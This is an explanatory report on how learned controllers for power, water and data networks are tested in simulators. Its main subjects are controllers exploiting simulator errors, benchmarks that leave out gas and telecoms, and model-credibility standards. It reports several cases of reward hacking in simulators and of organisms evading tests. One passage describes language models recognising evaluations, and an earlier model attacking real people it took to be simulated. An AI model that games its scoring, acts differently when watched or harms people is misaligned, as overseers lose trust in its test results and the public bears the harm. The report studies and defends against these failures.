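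A simplified calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose small changes to a network's d adjustable numbers do not affect its real performance but change the simulator's error linearly, with a random slope of typical size σ for each number. A random change of length 1 then shifts the simulated score by about σ, so the best of 100 random changes gains about 2.5σ and the best of a million gains about 4.9σ. A change of the same length that follows the gradient gains about σ√d. For a network with 10,000 adjustable numbers, that is 100σ, or 40 times the gain from the best of 100 random changes. Real training gains less, because many of the numbers barely affect the network's behaviour and errors do not keep growing linearly.

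### Exploits in simulated physics

The oldest documented cases come from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures by copying the highest scorers with random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts. In one, Karl Sims tried to evolve swimming creatures. Some twitched small body parts so fast that the simulator's numerical errors accumulated and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. In another, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced very small creatures that sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator's correction pushed them along.

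The account closest to infrastructure dates from 1997, when Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They produced a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero and so scored a violent stop as perfectly gentle.

Correcting the simulator sometimes solves the problem. Sims's creatures evolved realistic ways of moving after the bugs were fixed. But when William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search placed every atom at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, and the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law. Lehman and colleagues selected stories from 90 submissions based on how interesting they were, so the collection can't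 show how often exploitation happens.

### Exploits in learned models

In model-based reinforcement learning, the software learns a simulator from recorded data, then trains or plans inside it. *RENEW* (2026) describes exploitation of the simulator's errors as the central vulnerability of this approach. This vulnerability matters for infrastructure because some digital twins, including the wastewater twin that Simethy and colleagues tested, learn their behaviour from plant data.

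David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber observed this effect in *World Models* (2018). They trained a model to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, using 10,000 recorded runs of the player moving at random. They then trained a controller entirely inside the model. In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed, though these movements had no such effect in the real game.

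Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how random the model's predictions were. The table shows how many time steps controllers survived on average, out of a maximum of 2,100, after training at different levels of randomness.

| Randomness of the model | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
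| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player moving at random survived 210 steps in the real game, so the controller with the best simulated score had learned nothing useful. The simulated scores come from models of different difficulty, so they are a poor basis for ranking the controllers. But a developer who had only the least random model would have seen a nearly perfect result. The controller had 1,088 adjustable numbers, and Ha and Schmidhuber trained it by evolution, which shows that a controller can exploit simulator errors without being a large network or being trained with gradients.

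More randomness helped because a trick that depends on one precise error stops working when the predictions vary. Too much randomness made the model too hard to learn from. Finding the best level required scores from the real game, and an operator has no safe way to collect equivalent data for a blackout.

Learned models are especially easy to exploit because training relies on their predictions for states the new policy reaches, which may be far from any in the recorded data, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains.

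An inaccurate model can also limit how much a policy improves without inflating its score. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) describes controllers for a fluid that is heated from below and starts with four circulating cells. Good policies reduced convection by merging these into two larger cells. A model trained on random actions could not predict the two-cell state, so policies trained in it stopped improving. A second model, trained alongside the policy, was less accurate at the start but more accurate once the two-cell state mattered.

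### Whether exploitation is avoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from the universities of Edinburgh and Stanford, calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that would perform better on the real system. For systems with a finite number of states and actions, it proves that almost any simulator is exploitable if policies can vary continuously, as neural networks can. The exceptions are simulators that score every policy the same or rank all of them correctly. The result also holds among nearly optimal policies, so a developer can't avoid the problem by discarding the poor ones.

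The proof does not show that training will find such a pair, and the two policies may differ by a trivial amount. The paper therefore also considers only disagreements larger than some tolerance c, in both directions. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, no such disagreement can arise while the controller's effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most:

H = [(1 + c) + √((1 − c)² + 4c/δ)] / 2

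Here δ is the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong outcomes at any step. For the voltage controller that acts once a minute, if δ is 0.001 and c is one minute's full reward, the safe horizon is about 33 steps, or roughly half an hour. If δ is 0.1, the horizon is about four steps. The formula comes from Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma and is just as hard to apply to a physical simulator.

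*Dream-MPC* (2026) offers some support for short planning horizons. Its controller plans a few steps ahead in a learned model, acts, then plans again from the new state. When the task was to swing up a two-jointed pendulum, predicted and actual returns differed little across three training runs, with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that the short horizon and constant replanning left the controller little room to exploit the model's errors. This is one easy task, though, and some infrastructure decisions need a longer horizon. A controller that fills a reservoir for tomorrow's demand, for example, has to plan at least a day ahead.

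### Evidence from infrastructure

Few cases of controllers exploiting errors in grid, building, water or network simulators have been published. The closest cases show the conditions for exploitation, but not a controller that took advantage of them. In *Imitation Game* (2024), a learned agent controlled the voltage on a standard test grid and used an internal model to predict the reward for each action. The model usually overestimated the reward because actions could break the rules for equipment connected to the grid. Such overestimates could steer training towards the wrong actions. Simethy and colleagues' wastewater twin came closer to showing exploitation, because its predictions tended to be wrong for the plans that an energy-saving controller would choose.

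This scarcity is weak evidence that infrastructure simulators are hard to exploit. Few learned controllers reach real equipment, where an exploit would become apparent, and developers who find one earlier have little reason to publish it. Lehman and colleagues observe that researchers usually fix such bugs and move on, so accounts of them spread mostly by word of mouth.

Some infrastructure controllers probably have fewer ways to exploit their simulator than a simulated creature does. A controller that can only move a transformer up or down one step has few ways to produce an absurd result, and an established power-flow program is unlikely to create energy from nothing. The simulator is more likely to leave out consequences and limits. For example, if disconnected customers return in the simulator at exactly their former demand, a policy may learn to disconnect and reconnect them freely,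 even though real heaters and air conditioners would all start at once when the power came back.

### Why more tests in the same simulator do not help

The regional operator tested the controller on 10,000 new emergencies, but in the same simulator used to train it. New emergencies can reveal a policy that has memorised its training cases, but not one that relies on an error present in every run. The policy that overloads lines between temperature checks would therefore pass all 10,000 tests.

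Extra runs only measure the inflated score more precisely. In the example of the 100 policies, 10,000 further runs would put the winner's success rate at 97.5 per cent, give or take 0.3 percentage points. The true rate of 95 per cent is far outside that margin because the margin accounts for luck in the choice of emergencies but not for errors in the simulator.

A controller can also behave differently when it is being tested. In another of Lehman and colleagues' accounts, Charles Ofria tested mutated digital organisms separately and removed any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The test always used the same inputs. Organisms evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs and resumed copying outside the test.

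Agents built on language models may recognise a test by reasoning about it. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96 per cent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe an earlier model that attacked real people and often reasoned, wrongly, that they were part of a simulation.

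### Independent test simulators

The most direct defence is to test the finished controller in a simulator that its developers did not use for training. If the second simulator's errors are independent of the first's, the highest-scoring of the 100 policies has an expected score in the second simulator equal to its true success rate, 95 per cent. The drop from 97.5 per cent in the first simulator shows that the earlier score was inflated.

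Independence is hard to achieve, though. If the two simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the winner's expected score in the second simulator is 96.5 per cent, so most of the inflation remains. Two companies can write separate software and still use the same line ratings, customer demand model and incorrect inverter settings. In 1996, for example, a second program that used the western utilities' shared database would also have lacked automatic generation control.

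The second simulator also loses its independence if developers test against it repeatedly. Suppose they score all 100 policies in two independent simulators and submit the one with the best average. The simulators' errors partly cancel, but the winner's average score is still about 1.8 points too high. A developer who retrains after each failure until a policy passes is selecting in a similar way. An outside tester could prevent this by keeping the second simulator private and limiting the number of attempts.

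When the simulators disagree, someone has to find out which is wrong. The controller may have exploited an error in the first, or the second may have an error of its own. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) make this a separate requirement for learned driving simulators in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*. Developers would need a method for attributing each failure to the simulator or to the policy. They note that such a method depends on data from real failures, which are scarce.

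### Ensembles that penalise disagreement

Developers can also build a defence into training by using an ensemble, a set of models trained separately for the same task. Suppose five models predict that an action will load a line to 79, 80, 81, 82 and 83 per cent of its rating, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. For a less familiar action, they predict 60, 72, 88, 95 and 110 per cent, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points. The training software subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the reward, so the policy gains little from actions whose predicted effects vary widely between models. Google DeepMind also used an ensemble for its work on data center cooling.

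*Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes uncertainty estimates as an important component of modern model-based methods. Estimates based on disagreement within an ensemble of models fail when the models share an error. For example, models fitted to the same records can agree on a wrong answer. Oefinger and colleagues therefore class such disagreement as a heuristic for uncertainty.

Exploitation can continue if the penalty is too small, but if it is too large, the policy stays close to what operators already do and there is little point in replacing them. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found existing methods too conservative for this reason. They trained their controller on a data center's own records because they considered simulators of server rooms too inaccurate. Training on records has a similar weakness,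 because the software can assign falsely high values to actions the records do not cover, and these errors build up as training continues.

The method discourages actions that differ from those in the records or that break a symmetry in the physics of heat flow. In 2,000 hours of trials in a working data center, it cut cooling energy by 14 to 21 per cent without violating a safety limit. This is good evidence that a controller can avoid harmful exploitation of simulator errors in a slow system with plentiful measurements, but much weaker evidence for emergencies, where there are few records to keep the controller close to.

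### Searching for disputed actions

Engineers can look for simulator errors deliberately instead of waiting for training to find them. With two simulators, they can train a policy to maximise its score in the first minus its score in the second. This produces a list of the actions on which the simulators differ most, which engineers can check against equipment manuals, bench tests or the judgement of experienced operators. According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt's experience with the aircraft brakes led to ideas about using evolution to test software.

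Grid researchers have built part of what this would need. *Adversarial Resilience Learning* (2018) describes a demonstrator in which several learning agents, each with its own sensors and controls, take turns acting on a simulated power grid to find its vulnerabilities. Because the demonstrator uses a single simulator, a weakness that an agent finds could belong to the real grid or only to the model. A second simulator would help to separate the two, but the search would still miss any error that both simulators share, and it could miss other errors that turn up in a later training run.

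### Checks against field data

Only measurements of the real system can reveal an error that every simulator shares. Replaying recorded events may still miss an exploit, because there are no recordings of actions that operators never took, such as deliberately overloading a line for four minutes in every five. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. A simulator trained on data from human drivers, for instance, is reliable only for the manoeuvres those drivers made.

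Oefinger and colleagues also compared two learned driving simulators and found that the one with the more realistic video was worse at following commanded actions. They would therefore accept a simulator's results as evidence only after someone had measured how well simulated outcomes predict real ones, within declared conditions.

The gap closes only if someone tries the new actions. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) recommends collecting more real data whenever a policy exploits the model, then retraining the model on that data. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) uses a similar loop for controllers that chlorinate drinking water. It trains a fast model of the network on initial data, then on that data mixed with new data from the best controllers so far. On a live network,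 the same loop would mean letting an unapproved controller set the chlorine level. A utility might allow that within narrow limits, because water quality changes slowly enough for staff to step in. The regional grid operator would have to wait for an emergency and then let the unapproved controller act.

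## Test environments that leave out other infrastructure

The fifth premise is that everything outside the simulator stays as its builders assumed. Every simulator has boundary assumptions, which are outside conditions it takes as given, such as working telecoms or fuel supply. A grid simulator that assumes a constant fuel supply could predict every current exactly and still show a gas-fired power station at full output after its gas had run out.

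### What the grid environments assume

Grid2Op, the platform behind the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, comes from RTE, which operates France's transmission grid. Each test uses a prepared series of values for every customer's demand and every generator's planned output. Grid2Op's documentation describes these series as fixed, so nothing, including the controller, can change them during a test. At each step, usually five minutes, the software reads the next values, applies the controller's action and calculates the flow on every line. The controller can raise or lower some generators within their limits. A fuel shortage could appear in the prepared series, but the controller's actions could never cause one.

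Grid2Op does simulate many problems within the grid itself. It can disconnect lines for planned maintenance, after a random fault or in a simulated attack, and it trips lines that stay overloaded for too long. It can also block actions at some lines or substations, which a tester could use to imitate a lost command link. But the standard set-up has no telecom network that could fail when it loses power. By default, the controller receives the full state of the grid without noise, according to an official Grid2Op tutorial. Planned maintenance lasts a set number of steps, so repair crews in effect always reach the site and finish on time.

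One competition environment includes control room staff in a limited way. The controller can warn a human that it would not survive the next hour if a particular line failed. When that line is attacked, the controller scores 2 points for a collapse it warned about and loses 10 for one it did not. It gains 1 point for surviving without a warning and loses 1 for a false alarm. If the chance of collapse is p, warning scores 3p − 1 on average and not warning scores 1 − 11p, so warning is the better choice when p exceeds one in seven. The scoring assumes that somebody receives the warning.

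Two newer benchmarks build on this platform and keep most of its assumptions. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) sets 39 tasks, each lasting a simulated month, on seven grids. It describes switching actions as almost free because they only involve operating a switch remotely, which is true while the telecoms work. Its list of ways to make the benchmark more realistic includes real data, systematic tests of single failures, and a distinction between on-site and remote maintenance, but leaves out fuel and telecoms.

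*MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) divides a grid among several controllers. In some tasks, each controller receives only the readings from its own substations and some from its neighbours, but those readings still arrive at every step. The benchmark also omits fast electrical transients and the detailed behaviour of inverters and protection equipment.

### Water and data networks

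EPANET, from the US Environmental Protection Agency, is the most widely used simulator of drinking water networks. It calculates flows, pressures and tank levels, and can calculate the cost of the pumps' electricity. It has no model of the electricity supply, so a pump runs whenever its schedule or control rule turns it on. An engineer can imitate a power cut by switching the pump off, and WNTR, a related tool developed with Sandia National Laboratories, has a function for this. The engineer still has to decide when the power fails and for how long.

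Leaving out power cuts matters less when a town stores more water. If the town uses 250 cubic metres an hour and its tank holds 2,000, a full tank lasts eight hours without pumping. A simulator that assumes constant power is therefore harmless for a one-hour cut, but in a two-day cut it would show the town still being supplied after the tank had run dry.

The open-source simulator ns-3 is a standard research tool for data networks. It follows individual packets through links and queues and represents delay, congestion and loss in detail. Its energy models mainly cover battery-powered wireless devices, and a wired router keeps running unless the tester's script shuts it down.

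| Environment | Telecoms | Fuel or electricity supply | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid2Op and its competitions | Complete readings by default; testers can block some actions | Planned output fixed in advance | Can receive warnings in one environment; maintenance ends on schedule |
| RL2Grid | Remote switching works | As in Grid2Op | No distinction between site visits and remote work |
| MARL2Grid-TR | Readings can be local, but they arrive | As in Grid2Op | Maintenance ends on schedule |
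| EPANET | Control rules act directly on pumps and valves | Pumps have power unless the user stops them | Not modelled |
| ns-3 | Modelled in detail | Wired equipment has power unless a script stops it | Not modelled |

These assumptions are circular. The grid environments assume that telecoms work, the telecom simulator assumes that electricity is available, and the water simulator assumes both. Each assumption may be reasonable on an ordinary day, but a large power cut can make several of them false within hours.

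### A feeder that looks cheap to disconnect

Suppose demand in the regional grid is 1,000 megawatts when a power station fails at 18:00, leaving 960 megawatts of supply for the whole evening. The learned controller has to shed 40 megawatts. Its reward deducts 5 points for each megawatt it cuts from homes and 1 point for each megawatt it cuts from industry, because an industrial feeder (a line that supplies a local area) has few customers. One industrial feeder carries exactly 40 megawatts. The controller disconnects it because that loses 40 points, while cutting the same amount from homes would lose 200.

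That feeder also powers a compressor that pushes gas to a 200-megawatt power station, and a telecom hub that carries readings and commands for 12 of the region's 60 substations.

| Time | Real system | Grid simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | Controller sheds the feeder; supply and demand balance at 960 MW | The same |
| 20:00 | The hub's batteries run out and 12 substations stop reporting | All 60 substations report |
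| 20:30 | Gas pressure drops too low and the gas-fired station stops; supply falls to 760 MW | Supply stays at 960 MW |
| Seconds later | Controller orders 200 MW of shedding, but 60 MW of it is behind the dead hub, so only 140 MW goes | Nothing to do |
| After that | Frequency keeps falling until backup relays cut at least another 60 MW | Test passed |

By the end of the evening, the real system has at least 240 megawatts disconnected instead of 40. If the later cuts all fall on homes, the true penalty is at least 40 + 200 × 5 = 1,040 points, more than five times the penalty for disconnecting homes at the start. The simulator records the run as a success with a penalty of 40 points.

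A longer test or more simulated emergencies would not reveal the problem, because the simulator does not connect the gas-fired station's output to the feeder. Operators who rotated cuts among 25 feeders would cut off this feeder in one emergency out of 25, whereas the controller would choose it whenever the feeder was large enough.

The public benchmarks would handle this case differently but no more usefully. Grid2Op by default treats any disconnected customer as a blackout and ends the test, and RL2Grid also ends a test when supply falls short of demand. Both would record a failure at 18:00, whichever feeder the controller chose. Since version 1.11.0, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op*, testers can turn on an option that lets a Grid2Op test continue after the controller disconnects a customer. With it on, the gas station would keep running and the controller could pass.

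### Texas in February 2021

During a severe cold spell in February 2021, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, ordered rotating power cuts that peaked at 20,000 megawatts. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell to less than half its January average, according to NERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Report*. Most of the gas production and processing sites that investigators surveyed were not listed as critical customers to protect from the cuts. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) concludes that the cuts contributed to the drop in gas production.

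The cuts were only one cause, as wells and gas plants also froze. Frozen generating equipment caused 44 per cent of the failures at power stations, and fuel problems caused 31 per cent. Human operators ordered the cuts to prevent a total collapse, so this kind of mistake can happen without a learned controller.

More than 14 million people in cities including Austin, Houston and San Antonio also had to boil their water, because pipes had burst and power cuts had lowered the pressure. NERC reports that the city of Denton lost its gas supply and then had to cut power to water pumping stations.

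An ordinary replay of this event could miss the link between power and gas. Engineers who replay a disturbance usually enter the recorded power station failures as inputs, so the simulator could match the recorded frequency closely without representing why the stations failed or whether the power cuts had contributed. A good match would support the grid model but not its boundary assumptions.

American rules now address the power grid's link to gas supply. In February 2024 FERC approved standard EOP-011-4, which requires transmission operators to identify critical gas sites and prioritize keeping them powered in their plans for shedding load. The order in the Federal Register (2024) allows 30 months from the standard's effective date to comply with that part, which puts the deadline in April 2027 by the order's formula. The standard also brings automatic load shedding into emergency planning,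 according to Texas RE's *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance*. A controller trained before a utility has finished listing its critical gas sites could still treat a gas compressor as low-priority load, and the gas provisions would not protect a telecom hub.

### Joining simulators together

Co-simulation links separate simulators, which exchange values at set times. In the feeder example, the grid simulator would signal to a gas simulator that the compressor had lost power. The gas simulator would calculate the falling pressure and return the amount of fuel left for the power station. Meanwhile, a telecom simulator would drain the hub's batteries and stop delivering readings. The combined model would then show the second shortage at 20:30, and the controller could learn to avoid causing it.

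HELICS, open-source software developed by several US national laboratories, coordinates such simulators. Each simulator requests the next time at which it needs to act, and HELICS lets it advance only when no other simulator can still send it data from an earlier time. This keeps the clocks consistent, but engineers still choose what data the simulators exchange and how often.

Timing errors can remain. Suppose the simulators exchange values every five minutes, and the hub has no batteries. News of the power cut may take up to five minutes to reach the telecom simulator, which may take another five to send out the loss of the link. For up to ten minutes, the controller receives readings that it would not have in reality. Exchanging values every second would reduce the maximum delay to two seconds, but a three-hour test would then need 10,800 exchanges instead of 36. Even a one-second interval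 is too long for a scheme as fast as Qatar's.

Missing data is probably the bigger obstacle. Modellers need to know which feeder powers which compressor, how long each hub's batteries last and which substations depend on that hub. Different companies hold this information and may consider it commercially sensitive or a security risk. If a test depends on 20 such links and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being modelled correctly, the chance that all 20 are correct is 36 per cent.

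A joined model also has to be checked by replaying recorded events, and good recordings are scarce. The Texas event was one of the largest of this kind, but FERC found that the exact extent of the damage from deliberate power cuts is unknown, because many sites were not identified as critical and the storm was cutting off power at the same time. Engineers would have trouble checking the link between a gas model and a power model from that event alone. Co-simulation therefore replaces an assumption known to be false with an estimate that may be untested. This is usually an improvement, provided that testers vary the estimate and don't treat it as a measurement.

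### Cutting and corrupting inputs

An easier method is dependency fault injection, in which testers cut or corrupt something the simulator would otherwise supply. They don't need a model of the telecom network to stop the readings from 12 substations, delay a command or shut down a gas-fired station. The team at Sandia and Texas A&M did this on a small scale when it cut off one substation's measurements. If the regional operator identified 20 outside supplies and cut each in turn during all 10,000 emergencies, it would need 200,000 runs, plus another 1.9 million to cut every pair of supplies.

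Grid2Op has an optional setting that adds random errors to the controller's readings to imitate noisy sensors, but a dead hub produces a different pattern of errors. If each of 12 substations has an independent error with a typical size of 5 megawatts, the errors partly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about 5 × √12, or 17 megawatts. If the readings freeze instead, and demand at each substation then rises by 5 megawatts, the total is wrong by 60 megawatts. A controller that copes with random noise could still fail when a group of readings freezes at the same time.

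Fault injection, however, tests how the controller responds to a loss, not whether it would cause one. If testers shut down the gas-fired station at 20:30 in every run, the controller loses the same 200 megawatts whichever feeder it sheds, so it has no reason to spare the one that powers the compressor. Testers would have to make the shutdown depend on which feeder is shed, which requires knowing that the station depends on that feeder. Once they know this, they can forbid the controller to shed it. A correct list of which feeders power which critical sites would prevent the failure in the example more cheaply than any simulator.

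### Assumptions as operating conditions

Some assumptions will remain untested, and the operator can write these into the approval as operating conditions. Each condition needs a measurement, a limit and a response when the limit is broken, so "telecoms are reliable" is too vague to enforce. A usable condition might allow the controller to act only while at least 57 of the 60 substations have reported within the past ten seconds. Another might forbid it from shedding any feeder on a critical list that the gas, water and telecom companies review every autumn. Someone also has to monitor the conditions after approval.

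Approving a controller only while certain conditions hold, such as working telecoms and fuel supplies, makes the safety claim narrower and more accurate. But these services are most likely to fail in the emergencies the operator wants the controller for. If one of the conditions fails in 30 of every 100 emergencies, the controller can help in at most 70, and the operator needs another way to handle the rest. A developer could also set conditions so strict that the approval was safe but nearly useless. The operator should therefore check how often each condition would have held in past emergencies, not over a whole year.

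### How much a simulator needs to include

No model can include everything. A model of a gas network would need to include its electricity supply, which may depend on cooling water, which depends on pumps. Grid2Op's documentation says that modelling everything that happens on even a power grid would be extremely difficult, and describes the platform as a research testbed that nobody has tested in production. The benchmarks are already hard without other sectors. On RL2Grid's 118-substation grid with maintenance, random outages and batteries, the best switching controller that Marchesini and colleagues report kept the grid running for an average of only 28 per cent of the month. Adding gas and telecoms could slow research without making it more useful.

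This is a good defence of the benchmarks, whose makers don't offer them as certification tests. Marchesini and colleagues state that controllers trained on MARL2Grid-TR are not directly deployable. The argument is weaker when an operator relies on such a test for approval. The operator needs to know which outside supplies the controller's actions can interrupt, and which tend to fail in the same emergencies, but doesn't need a model of everything. The compressor and the hub meet both conditions. The supply of replacement transformers meets neither within a three-hour emergency, so the simulator can safely leave it out.

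Simulator tests of hand-written schemes can leave out the same links, but engineers can read a hand-written shedding list and ask the gas company about each feeder on it. A learned controller may have no such list. Control room operators can also change a decision when the gas company phones, whereas a learned controller's decision can change only if its designers gave it that information as an input or gave someone the authority to overrule it.

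## How medicine, aerospace, nuclear power and road transport judge models

Medicine, aerospace, nuclear power and road transport also depend on simulations of events that are too dangerous to stage, such as an implant breaking inside a patient or reactor fuel overheating. Each industry has developed written procedures for deciding how far to trust a model. The regional grid operator could follow most of the steps, but would struggle to produce some of the evidence the procedures require.

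### Credibility and context of use

Credibility is justified trust in a model's predictions for a specific context of use, meaning the question the model is used to answer and how much weight the answer carries. The same model can therefore be credible for one purpose and not for another.

Suppose the regional operator could use its grid simulator to compare ten controllers and decide which deserve further study, to check a controller that only advises human staff, or to approve a controller that opens breakers on its own. A simulator error in the first use wastes some research time. In the second, experienced staff may notice bad advice and ignore it. In the third, the same error could black out a city, so the operator needs much stronger evidence that the simulator is right.

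### Medical devices

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for judging models of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration built on it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), its guidance for manufacturers who submit simulations as evidence. Pathmanathan (2024), who presented the guidance for the agency in a webinar of the same title, describes a nine-step process.

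The manufacturer first states a question of interest, which must be about the real world and reasonably narrow. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. In Pathmanathan's example, the question is whether a device will resist fatigue fracture under the worst radial loading it is likely to experience. The manufacturer then states the context of use, which in this example is combining the simulation with physical fatigue tests to estimate a safety factor.

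The third step is to assess model risk, the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision that causes harm. V&V 40 treats it as a combination of model influence (how much the decision depends on the model rather than on other evidence) and decision consequence (how much harm a wrong decision could do). This can be thought of as influence times consequence, but engineers usually rate each one as low, medium or high rather than multiplying numbers.

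A hypothetical example shows why a model's influence on a decision should be considered together with the consequences of a wrong decision. Suppose wrongly approving a grid controller would cost $200 million, and the simulator wrongly passes 2 per cent of the controllers it tests. If the operator relies on the simulator alone, the expected loss per controller tested is $4 million. If a separate field test would catch three-quarters of these errors, the expected loss falls to $1 million. The loss falls because the decision depends less on the simulator, even though the simulator is no more accurate.

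In the next three steps, the manufacturer chooses the evidence, sets a target for each kind and explains why meeting the targets would be enough. In Pathmanathan's example for a bench test, the lowest grade is a single sample, the middle grade is several samples but too few for statistics, and the highest is a statistically relevant number. The manufacturer chooses a target grade according to model risk. FDA recommends that manufacturers show it this plan before doing the work, which also makes it harder to lower a target after seeing the results.

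The manufacturer then collects the evidence, judges whether it is adequate and reports on the model's credibility separately from the simulation's results. A model that misses a target may still be usable. For example, a larger error may be acceptable if the prediction is far from the safety threshold.

V&V 40 implicitly assumes that engineers can validate the model against planned, well-controlled bench tests. FDA accepts a wider range of evidence, including calibration data, tests in living subjects and comparisons with a population of patients. It also accepts emergent behaviour, where the model reproduces a known real-world phenomenon that nobody programmed into it directly. A grid simulator would provide this kind of evidence if it produced growing power swings that nobody had coded. The wider range would help a grid operator, who can bench-test a relay but not a regional grid. However,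 FDA sets no minimum level of credibility, so the result depends heavily on the judgement of the engineers and clinicians who review the evidence.

The guidance covers models built from first principles, such as the laws of physics, and excludes standalone machine-learning models. In a hybrid model, it covers only the first-principles parts. The exclusion applies to the simulator, not the product under test, so a similar rule for infrastructure would not by itself exclude learned controllers. An operator could use the procedure to assess a conventional power-flow simulator, but not a twin that learned its behaviour from plant data, like the one Simethy and colleagues built for wastewater treatment.

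### Aerospace

NASA developed its modelling standard after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003. During that flight, engineers had used a model calibrated on much smaller pieces of insulating foam to estimate the damage from a foam strike. The current edition, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), contains 43 requirements for what modellers must do and report, and leaves the methods to each discipline. As in V&V 40, engineers judge how critical a model is by its influence and the consequences of a wrong decision.

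The 2024 edition divides the assessment in two. The capability assessment covers the model itself, including the source of its data, its verification and validation, and how its developers reviewed and managed the work. The results assessment covers one use of the model, including input quality, uncertainty and the robustness of the results. This division is useful for grid simulators because even a well-validated simulator will give the wrong answer if someone enters last year's relay settings, and an operator who looked only at the capability assessment would miss the mistake.

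NASA grades each factor on a scale from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. In the 2016 edition, a model reaches level 2 for validation when its key outputs agree with data from a sufficiently similar system. Level 3 requires agreement with the real system in a representative environment. Level 4 requires all of the model's outputs to agree with data from the real system, over its full range of operation and in its real operating environment.

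A simulator for routine voltage control could conceivably reach level 4, because a grid produces data on ordinary voltages every day. The full range of operation for a simulator of regional emergencies includes cascading failures and voltage collapse, so the operator would need recordings of the blackouts that the controller is supposed to prevent.

NASA has the same difficulty with new spacecraft, which engineers cannot test in their full operating environment before launch. The levels are therefore not a universal pass mark, and each project defines its own acceptance criteria, which a designated technical authority must approve. A project can accept a model with a validation score of 2, but its managers will know the score. The regional operator would benefit from the same information, because it cannot tell from 10,000 passes whether the simulator scores 1 or 4.

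In February, NASA (2026) approved the standard's accompanying handbook, which adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models. FDA's guidance, by contrast, excludes standalone machine-learning models. But the handbook only offers suggestions for meeting the standard and adds no binding requirements.

### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most detailed procedure for physical experiments. Its Regulatory Guide 1.203 describes how developers should build and assess models of reactor accidents. According to the notice announcing it, NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2006), the guide applies to events within a plant's design basis, meaning events its designers planned for. NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), a companion document for the agency's reviewers, sets out the requirements a model must meet.

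The developer starts with one accident, such as a broken coolant pipe, and a figure of merit, such as the highest temperature the metal cladding around the fuel will reach. The developer then lists the physical processes in the accident and ranks them by their effect on that figure. Important processes need accurate models and detailed assessment, while less important ones can have cruder models.

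Developers then compare the model with two kinds of experiment. Separate-effects tests examine one process at a time, such as how quickly steam cools a heated rod, and show how uncertain each part of the model is. Integral tests examine several processes together in a rig that represents the reactor's cooling system. Developers need both, just as grid planners have to validate models of both single plants and the whole grid. The NRC also requires developers to compare predictions with every important measured variable, to expose errors that cancel each other out.

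Most rigs are smaller than a reactor, so developers also need a scaling analysis. Suppose a rig is a quarter of the reactor's height. The time water takes to fall is proportional to the square root of the height, so water falls through the rig in half the time. If the rig's metal walls are as thick as the reactor's, they still take just as long to cool. The ratio

Π = (time for water to fall) / (time for the walls to cool)

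is then half its value in the reactor, and the walls will have given up too little of their heat by the time the water arrives. Cooling time is roughly proportional to the square of the thickness when heat has to travel through the metal, so walls about 71 per cent as thick would restore the ratio. Rarely can one rig preserve every such ratio. NRC therefore requires developers to identify the distortions that remain and evaluate their effect.

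Finally, the developer compares the model's uncertainty with the safety margin. American rules limit the temperature of the fuel cladding to about 1,204°C after a loss of coolant. If a model predicts a peak of 1,050°C, the combined uncertainty has to be smaller than the 154-degree margin. For some accidents, developers can instead use deliberately pessimistic assumptions. That is harder on a grid, because an assumption can be pessimistic for one danger and optimistic for another. Assuming high demand, for instance, makes a fall in frequency look worse but a rise in voltage look milder.

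Two of the NRC's rules would be awkward for digital twins and learned controllers. One requires developers to do all their assessments with a frozen version of the model, and to justify any exception, because even small changes can have unexpected effects. But a digital twin is useful because its operator keeps updating it. The operator could freeze a copy for certification and repeat the validation before adopting each update, but the certified copy would then gradually fall behind the real grid.

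NRC's procedure also requires developers to name the accident scenarios in advance, and it offers no way to validate a model for any others. It could therefore support approval of a learned controller for a list of emergencies, but not for its ability to adapt to unforeseen disturbances. That ability was part of the reason Summers and colleagues proposed a learned protection scheme.

### Road vehicles

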